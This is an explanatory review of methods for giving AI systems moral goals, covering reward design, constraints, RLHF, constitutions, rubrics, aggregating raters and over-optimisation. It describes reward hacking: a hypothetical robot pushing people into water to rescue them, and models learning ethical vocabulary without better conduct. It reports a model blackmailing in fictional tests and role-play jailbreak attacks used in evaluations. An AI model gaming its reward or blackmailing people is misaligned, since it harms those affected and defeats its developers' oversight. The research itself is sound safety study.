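If the designers of the bridge robot simply reward it for each rescue, it earns more by pushing people into the water and pulling them out again, much as the boat in CoastRunners earned more by circling three targets. A higher ethical weight makes this worse because it increases the reward for each rescue.

The table shows the effects of two repairs the designers make, again with invented numbers. An episode lasts 100 steps. The delivery takes 20 steps and earns 10 points, which leaves 80 steps. Normally one person falls in by accident. A robot that pushes people in can complete one push and rescue every four steps, or 20 in the remaining 80. If the robot stands in the middle of the narrow bridge, people have to squeeze past, and eight fall in without the robot touching them.

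| What the robot does, besides delivering | 5 points per rescue | Also −6 per push | −6 per person entering the water, for any reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescues the one person who falls | 15 | 15 | 9 |
| Pushes 20 people in and rescues them | 110 | −10 | −10 |
| Obstructs the bridge and rescues eight people | 50 | 50 | 2 |
| Keeps everyone off the bridge | 10 | 10 | 10 |

A penalty for pushing makes the original trick no longer worthwhile, but the robot now gets the most reward by obstructing the bridge, because the penalty applies only to collisions. The designers can respond by penalizing the robot whenever anyone enters the water, whatever the cause, but then it gets the most reward if nobody uses the bridge. The reward never included people's freedom to cross the river, so the robot loses no reward by taking that freedom away.

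The designers could also penalise the robot for blocking people's way, once they had defined blocking. A sceptic of this approach will expect the need for repairs to continue indefinitely. Still, the repairs help here, since closing a bridge is much better than throwing people off it. The designers could find these loopholes with pencil and paper because every term is explicit and the table has only four rows. But a real robot has vastly more options, and training searches through them more thoroughly than the designers can.

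### Norms as constraints

An agent will accept a penalty if the action that incurs it earns enough reward. Dargasz therefore suggests handling the two duties on the bridge differently. The robot can learn to rescue people through rewards, while a separate mechanism blocks any action that would push someone into the water.

Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, build constraints into training. Their example is a home care robot that reminds a person to take her medication, helps her shower and makes breakfast. A reward for speed would favour whichever order is quickest. But breakfast should follow the shower on most days, medication should follow breakfast except on fasting days, and she is allowed to linger over her coffee. These norms are fairly easy to state in words but very hard to translate into reward values.

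In their method, the reward covers only the mission, and a logical formula expresses the norm. For example, a formula can require at least a 0.85 probability that the agent reaches its goal without first entering a hazard. The algorithm starts from a policy that satisfies the formula, then goes through the possible situations one at a time. In each, it discards the actions that would make the probability of compliance too low, and switches to the most rewarding remaining action if that improves on the current choice. It repeats this until a full pass changes nothing.

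Makarova and Abbas prove that the result satisfies the norm and that no permitted change in a single situation would improve it. A better policy may still exist if reaching it requires changing several choices at once. They tested the method on two toy problems, with four and six situations. On the larger one, with the hazard formula above, the basic algorithm got stuck at an inferior policy. Letting it sometimes pick a permitted action at random helped, but even at the best setting only 42 of 100 runs found the best policy.

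So the agent complied with the norm and sometimes did its job less well than it could have, which is the right priority for a moral requirement. Deciding where to set the threshold is harder. Makarova and Abbas say that engineers often derive such numbers from failure rates and from what counts as acceptable in a given use. That is reasonable for a faulty sensor, but for a duty not to injure people, choosing between 0.85 and 0.99 is a moral decision of the same kind as choosing a weight.

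Sileno and Zurek (2026), in *Norms, Values, and other Ethical Constructs*, draw a similar division, treating norms as conditions to satisfy and values as objectives to pursue within them. They warn that the conditions may be incomplete, misinterpreted or out of date, and may rule out very valuable conduct, so somebody has to keep reviewing them. A rule against touching people on the bridge is incomplete because it leaves the robot free to obstruct them, and the robot will learn to do so if that increases its reward.

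### Combining principles with learning

Rules also conflict. In one of Isaac Asimov's stories, a robot finds that moving in either direction would bring it closer to breaking one of its laws, so it stands still and leaves its human colleagues in danger. Tennant and colleagues use the story to argue against purely rule-based agents. Nobody can define harm for every situation a robot might face, and people cannot always put their preferences into words. But Tennant and colleagues are also wary of systems that learn morality entirely from examples or feedback, because these systems offer no guarantees and are vulnerable to reward hacking.

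They recommend hybrids, in which people state a principle and the agent learns how to act on it. Examples include moral reward terms, constrained learning, and training a language model against written principles. This division of labour seems sensible because a person can say "do not exploit those who cooperate" more easily than they can list every move that would count as exploitation. But the agent still optimises whatever objective the principle was turned into, so a hybrid still has the bridge robot's problem, though how much this matters in practice is partly an empirical question.

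### Evidence from text games

The best-known early test used MACHIAVELLI, a set of 134 text adventure games that Alexander Pan and others released in 2023. Players read a scene and choose what to do next. Annotations record whether each choice involves wrongdoing such as killing, deception or stealing, so researchers can count an agent's violations as well as its points.

Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, trained agents on ten of the games. One set learned only to score points. Another set used an artificial conscience, the 2023 researchers' term for a language model that predicts whether an action is immoral, harmful to others or power-seeking. Its training subtracted a fixed penalty from the estimated value of each action the model flagged.

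The agents without a conscience won 29.7 per cent of the available points and committed 62 per cent more violations than an agent that chose at random. Agents with a conscience won 27.7 per cent and committed only 6 per cent more violations than the random agent. The moral penalty therefore removed about nine tenths of the extra violations and lowered the agents' score by two percentage points. This is good evidence that a moral term can work without being tuned to a particular game.

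But random play is a low standard. The agents with a conscience killed slightly more often than the random agent, while an agent that used the games' own annotations to avoid killing did so less than a third as often. Mujtaba and colleagues also found that when they steered agents by one kind of violation, killing and physical harm tended to fall when deception and spying rose, and vice versa. They think this happens because the games often offer a milder wrong as the alternative to a serious one. An agent that lies to a guard instead of killing him has improved, but designers who measured only killing would miss the lie.

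### Rewarding moral reasoning

Developers of language models can also reward the reasoning that leads to a choice. An and Du (2026), in *MoralReason*, tried to teach a small model, Qwen3-4B, to reason as a utilitarian, a follower of duties or a virtue ethicist. They used dilemmas on which the three frameworks disagree, such as whether to kill a wounded enemy who will soon be able to fight again. The correct answers were the conclusions that another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, had reached by reasoning through each dilemma from each standpoint.

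A choice that matched the framework earned 3 points, the opposite choice lost 1, and an unclear answer lost 3. To encourage the right sort of reasoning, An and Du added 0.3 points for each word in the response that appeared on a list of the framework's typical vocabulary, up to 2 points.

The word list is a crude proxy for moral reasoning. An and Du capped the vocabulary bonus so that it could never outweigh the decision. A wrong choice with every bonus earns 1 point, while a right choice with none earns 3. But the training method compares four responses to the same dilemma. When all four make the same choice, only vocabulary separates their scores, so the model still learns to use more of the listed words, whether or not its reasoning improves.

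An and Du trained the model on 119 dilemmas and tested it on 50 new ones, using prompts that did not mention any framework. They scored its agreement with each of the three frameworks so that the scores add up to 1. Utilitarian training raised the utilitarian score from 0.207 to 0.964, and duty-based training raised the duty-based score from 0.207 to 0.657. Virtue ethics training lowered the virtue ethics score from its starting value of 0.586.

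The utilitarian result is large enough to show that the model learned something it could apply to new cases. The duty-based figure calls for more caution because An and Du report the best score each model reached at any point in training, and this one peaked halfway through and then declined. Picking the highest of several noisy scores on the same 50 dilemmas also favours scores that are high by chance. The test measured only choices, so we can't tell from it whether the models' reasoning improved or they only learned the right vocabulary.

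Singh replaced the word list with a judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which scored the model's reasoning from 0 to 4. The score depended on whether the reasoning was good, fitted a duty-based framework and supported the chosen action, and the judge deducted marks for gaming the test. The models trained by playing the prisoner's dilemma and were then tested on unrelated stories with four possible actions, which the researchers had rated from 0 (ethical) to 1 (unethical).

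Under ordinary conditions, training had small and mixed effects. The average rating of the largest model's choices, where lower is better, fell from 0.048 to 0.032, while a smaller model's rose from 0.050 to 0.067. Training helped more clearly when hostile instructions pressed the largest model to set ordinary morality aside, for instance by citing a bogus expert or asking it to play a scheming character from fiction. Averaged over five such attacks, the untrained model's rating rose by 0.175, but the rating of a version that had met attacks of this kind during training and received the judge's scores rose by only 0.030. The rating of a third version, trained the same way on random scores, rose by 0.168, so the content of the judge's scores made the difference. The version trained on the judge's scores remained vulnerable to role-play, and its rating rose from 0.045 to 0.167 when the attack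 named a fictional schemer to imitate.

It is less clear what the judge was measuring, because nobody had checked its scores against human moral judgement. Singh acknowledges that a model might learn the judge's moral leanings, or stylistic habits that it scores highly, such as naming ethical theories. After training, the largest model's accuracy on a separate set of 200 questions about everyday wrongs and duties fell from 78 to 66.5 per cent. The judge gave almost every response from a much smaller model the same score, and Singh concludes that the model learned to talk ethically without acting accordingly.

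The judge also weakens the original argument for explicit requirements, because people can read its instructions but cannot inspect how it applies them. In that respect it resembles reward models trained on human judgements.

### What a single number can express

All these methods except the logical constraints produce one number per step. Many researchers accept the reward hypothesis, which holds that any goal can be expressed as maximising the expected sum of such numbers. David Silver and colleagues defend this view, writing that a scalar reward "can represent weighted combinations of objectives", but *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), which quotes them, disputes that this is sufficient.

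Suppose a hospital has one kidney and two equally ill patients, A and B. Many people think tossing a coin is fair, and better than always choosing A or always choosing B. Let the reward be a if A gets the kidney and b if B does. The average return from tossing a coin is (a + b)/2, which can never be higher than both a and b, so no reward for the outcome can make the coin toss the uniquely best policy. The hospital could reward the act of tossing a coin, but then it would have to anticipate and list each fair procedure.

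Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove much more general results about rewards that depend only on the current situation and action. They consider tasks with several objectives, risk-sensitive tasks, and modal tasks, which concern what could happen as well as what does. For example, a duty to leave a patient able to change her mind would be a modal requirement. For each class, they determine exactly when a scalar reward can express the task and find that in most instances it cannot.

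*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) proves that a suitable reward exists if the goal satisfies certain rationality conditions, similar to those economists use to derive utility functions. The two results are compatible. Someone who strictly prefers the coin toss violates one of the standard conditions. A defender of scalar rewards can call that preference irrational, a defender of fair lotteries will reply that the condition leaves out fairness, and mathematics cannot settle which of them is right.

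The practical damage is often smaller than it seems, because designers often need the reward only to make the right policy optimal, not to rank all the others correctly. Ethical embedding shows that a weighted sum can do this even when morality takes absolute priority over the task.

### Whether a reward can represent a prohibition

A further doubt is whether rewards can represent every kind of moral claim. In *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) draw on the philosophical study of norms to argue that rewards can represent how good an action is, or how strong a reason there is for it, but not that it is forbidden. Rewards come in degrees, as goodness does, but an action can't be more or less right, wrong, required or forbidden. For example, a penalty of 100 points for lying can represent a lie as very bad, but the agent still gains by lying if the lie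 brings it 101 points.

Actions can still be judged right or wrong at the level of the policy. Given a reward function for morality alone, an action is right if it belongs to the policy that maximises that function. This requires designers to keep the moral reward separate. Knoks and Slavkovik criticise an earlier project that taught a program to play Pac-Man without eating ghosts, because its learned rewards blended the moral penalty with ordinary game points, so that nothing in them identified any behaviour as moral.

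Even a separate moral reward is a single number. Breaking a promise and letting a child drown are bad in different ways, but the number records only a total. Knoks and Slavkovik doubt that reasons can always be added up.

### Keeping the objectives separate

Supporters of multi-objective reinforcement learning accept much of this criticism and respond by replacing the single reward number with a list of numbers. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proposes a separate number for each aspect of alignment, and *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends the same approach because it keeps ethical trade-offs explicit. A designer can then compare policies that do well on different objectives before deciding how to balance those objectives.

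Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues extend the guarantee of ethical embedding to several moral values in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems*. They rank the values, and the agent maximises the first, then the second as far as the first allows, and so on. Knoks and Slavkovik prefer this to the single-reward approaches they examine, but object to the fixed ranking. A person's welfare matters more than a promise when keeping a dinner appointment would mean letting a child drown, but in other situations the promise may matter more. They also object that the agent's own success counts as one of the ethical values and may rank above some of the others.

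With separate objectives, designers can also decide when to combine them, and this turns out to matter. Suppose one agent harms one creature in every game, while another harms none in nine games and ten in the tenth. Both average one per game, so an ordinary penalty costs them the same. Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, argue that good conduct in nine games does nothing for the creatures harmed in the tenth. They therefore score each game as a whole:

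u = g(v) · R − ρ · v

R is the game score, v is the number of violations, and ρ is the penalty for each violation. The factor g(v) is close to 1 while violations stay within a set limit and close to 0 beyond it. An agent that exceeds the limit loses nearly all credit for that game and cannot recover it in the next one.

They compared this rule with other methods in Craftax, a survival game in which harmless animals are an easy source of food. Agents with no moral term in their reward killed such an animal in 95 per cent of games. The methods had similar average scores and average violations, but they differed in how often agents broke the limit in individual games. When allowed one killing per game, agents trained on the new rule exceeded that limit in 0.4 per cent of games, compared with 1.3 per cent for agents whose penalty adjusted automatically to meet an average limit and 13.8 per cent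 for agents with a fixed penalty. The fixed-penalty agents scored slightly higher in the game. When the violation was cutting too much wood, agents trained on the new rule exceeded the limit in 10 per cent of games, compared with 55 per cent for those with the adjusting penalty.

These results come from a single game with three training runs per method, but they show that the form of a moral term can matter as much as its weight. They also show that agents may use a stated tolerance, since those with a budget of one killing used it in about half their games.

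Singh and colleagues also tested whether learning the rule works better than stating it. They trained a small network on examples labelled according to a strict version of their rule, then used its output as the reward. It usually did no better than the stated rule. In one task, where no training example contained more than one violation, the network rated a high-scoring game with three violations above a game with one. Supporters of explicit requirements can fairly cite this result, since the written formula would not rank the games this way.

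The same task shows that a moral requirement can be written into the reward as a separate objective and still be measured badly. The task was meant to teach proportionate force, but it used distance as the measure, counting the killing of any hostile creature more than five tiles away as unprovoked. An archer can shoot from that distance, so an agent that killed one in self-defense would lose points for aggression. Singh and colleagues point out this flaw, and anyone who reads the rule can see it.

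## The case for learning the moral goal from human judgement

Most people can see that an archer who shoots an attacker in self-defence has done nothing wrong, even if they could not define proportionate force well. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) write in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that people are far better at recognising acceptable behaviour than at stating formally what makes it acceptable. The second position is that designers should therefore collect people's judgements of particular cases and use a training procedure to infer the goal behind them.

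Learning from human judgement may also partly address the problem of omitted features. Someone who compares two answers can react to anything in them, including a cruel aside that no designer thought to penalise. Tennant and colleagues note that developers have used this method to make language models less toxic without having to define toxicity in every possible wording. They add that an agent that keeps learning can adapt as a society's morals change.

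### Inferring a reward from conduct

Ordinary reinforcement learning searches for the best behaviour under a given reward function, while inverse reinforcement learning takes observed behaviour, usually an expert's, and searches for a reward function that would make it the best choice. Suppose care workers knock before entering a resident's room even when they are running late. A reward for speed alone can't explain this, but a reward for both speed and privacy can. A robot trained on the second reward might then close the door before helping someone wash, even though nobody had demonstrated that behaviour.

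However, many reward functions fit the same conduct. A reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour, because it makes all behaviour equally good, so researchers have to add assumptions to rule it out. Conduct is also only a proxy for values. Care workers who stop knocking on residents' doors when the home is short of staff may value privacy as much as ever. Finally, learning from conduct requires people who can demonstrate the right behaviour, and many more people can recognise it than demonstrate it.

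### From comparisons to a reward model

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people only have to recognize good behavior. Developers use a language model they have already trained to follow instructions as the reference policy. It writes two replies to the same prompt, and a rater, usually a paid contractor, picks the better one. Suppose a woman asks whether her dog would have lived if she had gone to the vet sooner. Reply A tells her that earlier treatment might have helped, but that the signs were easy to miss. Reply B lists the symptoms she overlooked. The rater picks A without having to specify how to weigh honesty against kindness.

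This setup already uses two proxies. The first is the rater, who stands in for the woman but is not grieving and will never learn whether the reply comforted her or made her feel worse. The second is the comparison, which stands in for the value of the replies but records only that A is better than B, not by how much or whether either is good.

The developers next train a reward model to predict such choices. It gives each reply a score r, and the Bradley-Terry formula, which statisticians have used since the 1950s, turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

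P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores give a probability of one half. Suppose the untrained reward model scores A at 0.4 and B at 1.0. The difference is −0.6, so the predicted probability that a rater will pick A is about 0.35. The penalty for this comparison, called the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the rater's choice. If the rater picked A, the loss is −ln 0.35 ≈ 1.04. Training adjusts the model to reduce the total loss over all comparisons. If it ends up scoring A at 1.5 and B at 0.3, the difference is 1.2, the predicted probability is 0.77 and the loss falls to 0.26. Adding 10 to both scores would not change the probability or the loss, because the formula uses only the difference.

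The reward model now scores replies in place of the rater. This makes the method affordable, because the model can score millions of replies that nobody has read. But it has to generalise from the replies, prompts and raters in the data to all the others, and it can get even simple cases wrong. Halpern and colleagues prove that a reward model that scores replies by a weighted sum of fixed features can score B above A even when every rater prefers A. The same few weights have to fit all the comparisons at once, so the weights that fit best overall can still get a unanimous comparison wrong.

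### Training on the learned reward

In the last step, reinforcement learning trains the language model to write replies that the reward model scores highly. For a policy π and a reference policy π_ref, the standard objective is to maximise

average of r(x, y) − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is a prompt and y is a reply written by π. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the new policy π has drifted from the reference policy π_ref. It is the average, over the new policy's replies, of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)). A reply that has become fifty times as likely contributes log 50, about 3.9, each time the new policy gives it. A larger β makes the penalty for drifting smaller, which lets training move the policy further from the reference.

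If training finds the exact optimum, the new probability of each reply is proportional to

π_ref(y|x) · e^(β·r(x, y))

Suppose the reference policy was equally likely to give the grieving woman reply A or reply B, whose scores differ by 1.2. With β = 1, reply A becomes 3.3 times as likely as B, and with β = 5, about 400 times as likely. A modest difference in scores can therefore almost completely determine which reply the chatbot gives, even when that difference is an error. The penalty gives some protection because it keeps the chatbot close to the reference policy. The reward model learned mostly from replies like that policy's, and its scores are less reliable for other replies.

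### Judgements under written principles

Human comparisons are expensive, and an outsider can't tell from them what standard the raters applied. In 2022, Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, introduced Constitutional AI, in which a language model judges replies by a written list of principles. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes its two stages. In the first, developers take a model trained only to be helpful and give it prompts designed to provoke harmful replies. The model answers them, criticises its answers using the principles and rewrites them. The developers then train a model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, the newly trained model writes pairs of replies, and another model chooses the less harmful reply in each pair according to a principle picked at random. These choices replace the human comparisons, and the rest of the procedure matches RLHF.

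Tennant and colleagues quote one of the principles, which begins "Please choose the assistant response that's more ethical and moral". This wording leaves the meaning of "ethical and moral" almost entirely to the judging model's interpretation, which becomes a proxy for what people would have thought.

Anthropic has since replaced the list with a long document that explains its reasons. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) say they generally favour good values and judgement over strict rules. For example, they warn that a model taught to always recommend professional help when people discuss their feelings, even when this doesn't help them, might learn that covering itself matters more than the person it is talking to. They also want Claude to consider users' long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests. Long-term flourishing is the intended goal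 here, and a rater's quick choice can miss it. *Living constitutions* (2026) observes that the document offers ethical considerations without specifying exactly what wisdom or virtue consists of.

Claude's constitution affects training partly through data that Claude produces. According to Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution*, Claude uses the constitution to write conversations, write replies that fit the constitution's values, and rank possible replies. Anthropic warns that its models do not always behave as it intends.

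In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared ways of closing that gap. They put Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional scenarios where it could pursue a goal unethically, for example by blackmailing someone, and it did so in 22 per cent of tests. Training on about 10,000 examples of an assistant declining similar opportunities reduced the rate only to 15 per cent. Choosing the examples by their scores from the RLHF reward model, which stands in for human raters, worked even less well. The researchers think its scores were a poor measure of proper conduct in such situations.

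A much smaller set of examples, in which users asked for advice about their own ethical dilemmas, did better. Claude rewrote each draft reply to fit the relevant part of the constitution. Training on these examples reduced the rate to about 1 per cent, compared with 19 per cent without the rewriting. This is good evidence that written principles can add something to examples of good behaviour. Most of these experiments trained the model to imitate replies, although the researchers report similar effects with reinforcement learning. The scenarios also tested wrongs that hardly anyone would defend, so they provide little evidence about how to handle values on which people disagree.

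OpenAI publishes a comparable document, the Model Spec. Its last update, in August 2026, clarified how assistants should relate to teenagers, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026). OpenAI writes the Model Spec mainly for people, whereas Anthropic writes its document mainly for Claude. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that some rules are fixed, while users and developers can override others, such as the default tone. For difficult cases, the document lists considerations to weigh and gives examples of good and bad replies. OpenAI trains its models to follow the document and tests them against it.

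OpenAI argues that even a sufficiently intelligent model needs more than an instruction to be helpful and safe, because "intelligence alone does not tell you what tradeoffs to make" in ethics. People still have to choose those trade-offs, so a model could comply perfectly with the document and still act on one that many people reject. OpenAI also accepts that a model may give the right replies in training for unintended reasons, and then behave differently in new situations.

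### Rubrics

A rubric is a checklist for marking a reply, much like the ones teachers use for essays. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes how rubrics extend reinforcement learning to open-ended questions, where no program can check the answer. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model write a separate rubric of 7 to 20 items for each prompt. A second model, the judge, then decided which items a reply satisfied. In one version of the method, the reward is the weight of the satisfied items divided by the total weight:

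r(x, y) = Σ wⱼ · cⱼ(x, y) / Σ wⱼ

Here wⱼ is the weight of item j, and cⱼ is 1 if the reply satisfies it and 0 if not. Essential items have a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3, and those for avoiding a common mistake 0.9.

Suppose a man with cancer asks whether he should stop chemotherapy. A rubric for the reply might have four items: it explains what stopping would probably mean (essential), asks what matters most to him (important), mentions palliative care (optional), and avoids pushing him towards either choice (a common mistake). A reply that does everything except ask what matters to him scores 2.2 out of a possible 2.9, or about 0.76. Adding the sentence "What matters most to you?" raises the score to 1, even if the rest of the reply is a lecture that leaves no room for his answer. The item about what matters to him is a proxy for a judgement about whether the reply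 treats him as a person with his own priorities.

Gunjal and colleagues trained a small model on about 20,000 medical prompts and tested it on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with rubrics written by doctors. In the best version, the judge saw the rubric but gave a single overall rating. This version scored up to 31 per cent higher, in relative terms, than a model trained on the judge's overall ratings without a rubric. It also did better than a version that added up the rubric items using fixed weights, which suggests that the addition loses something an overall judgement keeps. Using one generic rubric for every prompt did worse than using a specific rubric for each.

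In a separate test on 1,000 conversations, training on rubrics that the language model wrote without help gave a score of 32.0 per cent. When the model could consult a reference answer while writing them, the score rose to 35.9 per cent, close to the 34.8 per cent for rubrics written by people. The method therefore still depended on expert knowledge, but experts did not have to write every item. The same small model judged both training and the main HealthBench comparison, so some of the gain there may reflect what that judge tends to accept. A similar method improved accuracy on multiple-choice science questions, where matching a judge's tendencies would not help.

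### When raters disagree

When two raters prefer different replies, standard RLHF treats the difference as noise, as if both were measuring the same thing and one made a mistake. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) argues that people can legitimately disagree because they have different values. A single reward model still has to give each reply one score, so it must combine the raters' values somehow.

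Suppose a man with dementia keeps asking where his wife is. She died two years ago, and his son asks a chatbot what to say. Raters 1 and 2 believe the son owes his father the truth and that every alternative is wrong, though some are worse than others. Rater 3 thinks the truth is the cruellest option, because the father will grieve again each time he hears it. The table shows how the raters rank four pieces of advice, and how often each piece would win a comparison with a randomly chosen one of the other three.

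| Advice | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gently tell him she has died | 1st | 1st | 4th | 67% |
| Change the subject | 2nd | 2nd | 1st | 78% |
| Say she is out shopping | 3rd | 3rd | 2nd | 44% |
| Say she will visit tomorrow | 4th | 4th | 3rd | 11% |

The last column is the Borda count, a voting rule. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that a reward model ranks replies by this rule when it learns from unlimited pooled comparisons and can give any scores. Changing the subject therefore gets the highest score, although two of the three raters think it wrong and would choose the truth instead. If the reward model fits the comparisons as closely as it can, this score is only about 0.45 higher than the score for telling the truth. But with β = 5 and a reference policy that gave both pieces of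 advice equally often, the chatbot would end up recommending changing the subject more than nine times as often as telling the truth.

A defender could call this a reasonable compromise, since no rater ranks it below second. Halpern and colleagues also note that the Borda rule tends to favour broadly acceptable replies over divisive ones. But the comparisons can't show whether a second choice is tolerable or just less wrong than the replies ranked below it.

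The result also depends on including the two lies, which no rater ranks first. Without them, the truth would win by two votes to one. If the system counted them as one option, the truth and changing the subject would tie. Halpern and colleagues consider this a particular danger with language models, because a model may produce many versions of the same answer, and the number of versions is not evidence of what people value. One remedy they describe gives less weight to replies that closely resemble others.

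Raters can also exploit the rule by misreporting their views. If rater 1, who cares about honesty, pretended to think that changing the subject was the worst option, that option's share would fall to 56 per cent and telling the truth would win.

Pooling also hides how much each person stands to gain or lose. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Suppose the information makes each of 80 wealthier students one point worse off and each of 20 poorer students 50 points better off. Providing it does far more good than harm, but 80 per cent of the comparisons favour leaving it out. The researchers prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from such comparisons alone, however many it has. Giving more weight to strong preferences would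 help the poorer students, but the researchers warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme views could also be dangerous.

### Replies from social choice and from separate models

*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) argues that developers should deliberately choose a rule for combining judgements, with help from social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions. They also need to decide whose judgements to combine. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that a reward model trained on an unrepresentative group of contractors doesn't capture society's preferences. In the dementia example, even a representative panel would probably not include the father.

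Many developers already take a majority vote on each pair before fitting the reward model. This changes the rule so that the reply that wins the most of these votes comes first. In the example, telling the truth comes first because it beats each alternative by two votes to one. Rater 3's objection then has no effect on the result.

Majority preferences can also form a cycle. If one rater ranks three replies A, B, C, another B, C, A and a third C, A, B, then most prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Nash learning from human feedback looks for a policy that, compared with any other policy, produces the preferred reply at least half the time, which doesn't require a single ranking. In this cycle, that policy gives each reply a third of the time. When a majority prefers one reply to each of the others, as with the truth in the dementia example, the policy always gives that reply.

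Halpern and colleagues give a mathematical argument for Nash learning. They divide the average benefit of the best possible policy by that of the policy a method chooses, in the worst case consistent with the raters' comparisons. When raters' choices follow their preferences very closely, this ratio is at least about twice as large for standard reward learning without a drift penalty as for Nash learning. No other method that sees one anonymous comparison per rater can guarantee a substantially smaller ratio than Nash learning. Still, a person asking a moral question may reasonably object to an answer chosen at random.

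Collecting more than one comparison from each rater may help. Suppose one reply gives everyone a benefit of 2, while another gives half the people 3 and the rest 1. If each rater makes only one comparison, the data can't distinguish raters who are all indifferent from two equal groups with opposite preferences, so they can't support a rule that prefers the more equal result. Halpern and colleagues cite work showing that, under certain conditions, two comparisons per rater are enough to identify the types of rater and apply any chosen rule to them.

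Siththaranjan and colleagues instead train a reward model to predict a range of scores for each reply, so that developers can see where judgements conflict. They tested it on data in which some raters judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. An ordinary reward model trained on both scored a harmful reply above a safe one for 25.1 per cent of prompts designed to defeat a chatbot's safeguards. Using the low end of the predicted range as the score reduced this to 13.4 per cent, while accuracy on ordinary questions of helpfulness fell only from 68.2 to 66.2 per cent. They did not train a chatbot on these reward models. Scoring replies by the low end of the range also gives something like a veto to anyone who strongly objects. It would favour changing the subject in the case of the son's question, since that is the only advice no rater ranks below second.

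Developers can also train a separate reward model for each group. MaxMin-RLHF, for instance, does this and then trains the policy to do as well as possible for the group it serves worst. Developers could instead have the chatbot offer several answers. It could explain to the son why some people would tell his father the truth and others would spare him, then let the son decide. Or developers could personalise the reward to each user, though Halpern and colleagues warn that this may reinforce users' existing views. These options suit a choice that the son is entitled to make himself. They are less useful when a user wants help reading a partner's private messages, because the chatbot either helps or refuses, and the result affects the partner whichever group the user belongs to.

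## The case for limiting how hard a proxy is optimised

Any reward developers use will differ from the intended goal somewhere, because rules written by hand leave things out and reward models trained on raters' choices make mistakes. Supporters of the third position accept this and want to limit how hard the reward is optimised. A school can use test scores to find pupils who need extra help, and this usually works well. If the school also ties teachers' pay to the same scores, teachers come under far more pressure to raise them, which gives them a reason to drill pupils for the test and neglect everything else.

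Fully optimising an incomplete proxy drives whatever it omits to a minimum, but the first improvements are often real, and a developer who stops in time can keep them. Limiting optimisation also offers some protection against harms that nobody has thought of, which a designer can't explicitly penalise. It requires less moral agreement than the other positions, since people who disagree about when a kind lie is acceptable can still agree that a chatbot shouldn't abandon its ordinary behaviour just to raise a single score.

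### Measuring over-optimisation

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI measured how far a developer can optimise a proxy before the harm begins. Asking people to judge answers throughout training would have cost too much, so the researchers instead used a fixed "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). They used the gold model to choose between pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these choices. Finally, they optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold model's score, which the optimisation never used.

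Besides reinforcement learning, they tried best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. They measured the distance d from the starting behaviour as the square root of the KL divergence. The gold scores fitted two formulas:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain in gold score. A larger α makes R rise faster, and a larger β makes the errors offset that rise sooner. Both numbers depend on the method and the reward model.

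Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.2 for best-of-n. The gold gain is then d − 0.2d², which peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5. Choosing the answer with the highest proxy score out of about 1,400 reaches this distance. Choosing from 60,000 raises the proxy score further, but the gold gain falls to about 1.16. In the real experiment, Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

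Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they tolerated more optimisation. A larger language model gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance. Penalising drift from the starting behaviour did not improve the gold score at any given distance. It had the same effect as stopping earlier, though the researchers warned that this result might depend on their settings.

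Their formula also suggests that collecting fresh judgements during training would help. Suppose that α is 1 and β is 0.5 for reinforcement learning. A single run to a distance of 4 gains about 1.2. Four runs to a distance of 1, each with a new reward model, gain 1 each, or 4 in total. This comparison assumes that distances add up and that α and β stay the same from run to run. The formula must also fail for very short runs.

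The gold model is only a stand-in for people. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their study, because raters can prefer answers that only seem to be what they want. They mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball. For moral goals, the gap between what a rater approves of and what is good may well be larger than the gap between two reward models, and these curves don't measure it.

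Later work has confirmed the initial rise and clarified the role of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proved in a simplified model that the gain in gold reward cannot exceed

σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the spread of gold rewards among possible answers, K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons in the data, and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. K limits how selective the policy can be, while M limits how much the developers know about which answers are good. Once K exceeds the second term, letting the policy drift further can't raise the ceiling, because there isn't enough data to choose more finely among the answers.

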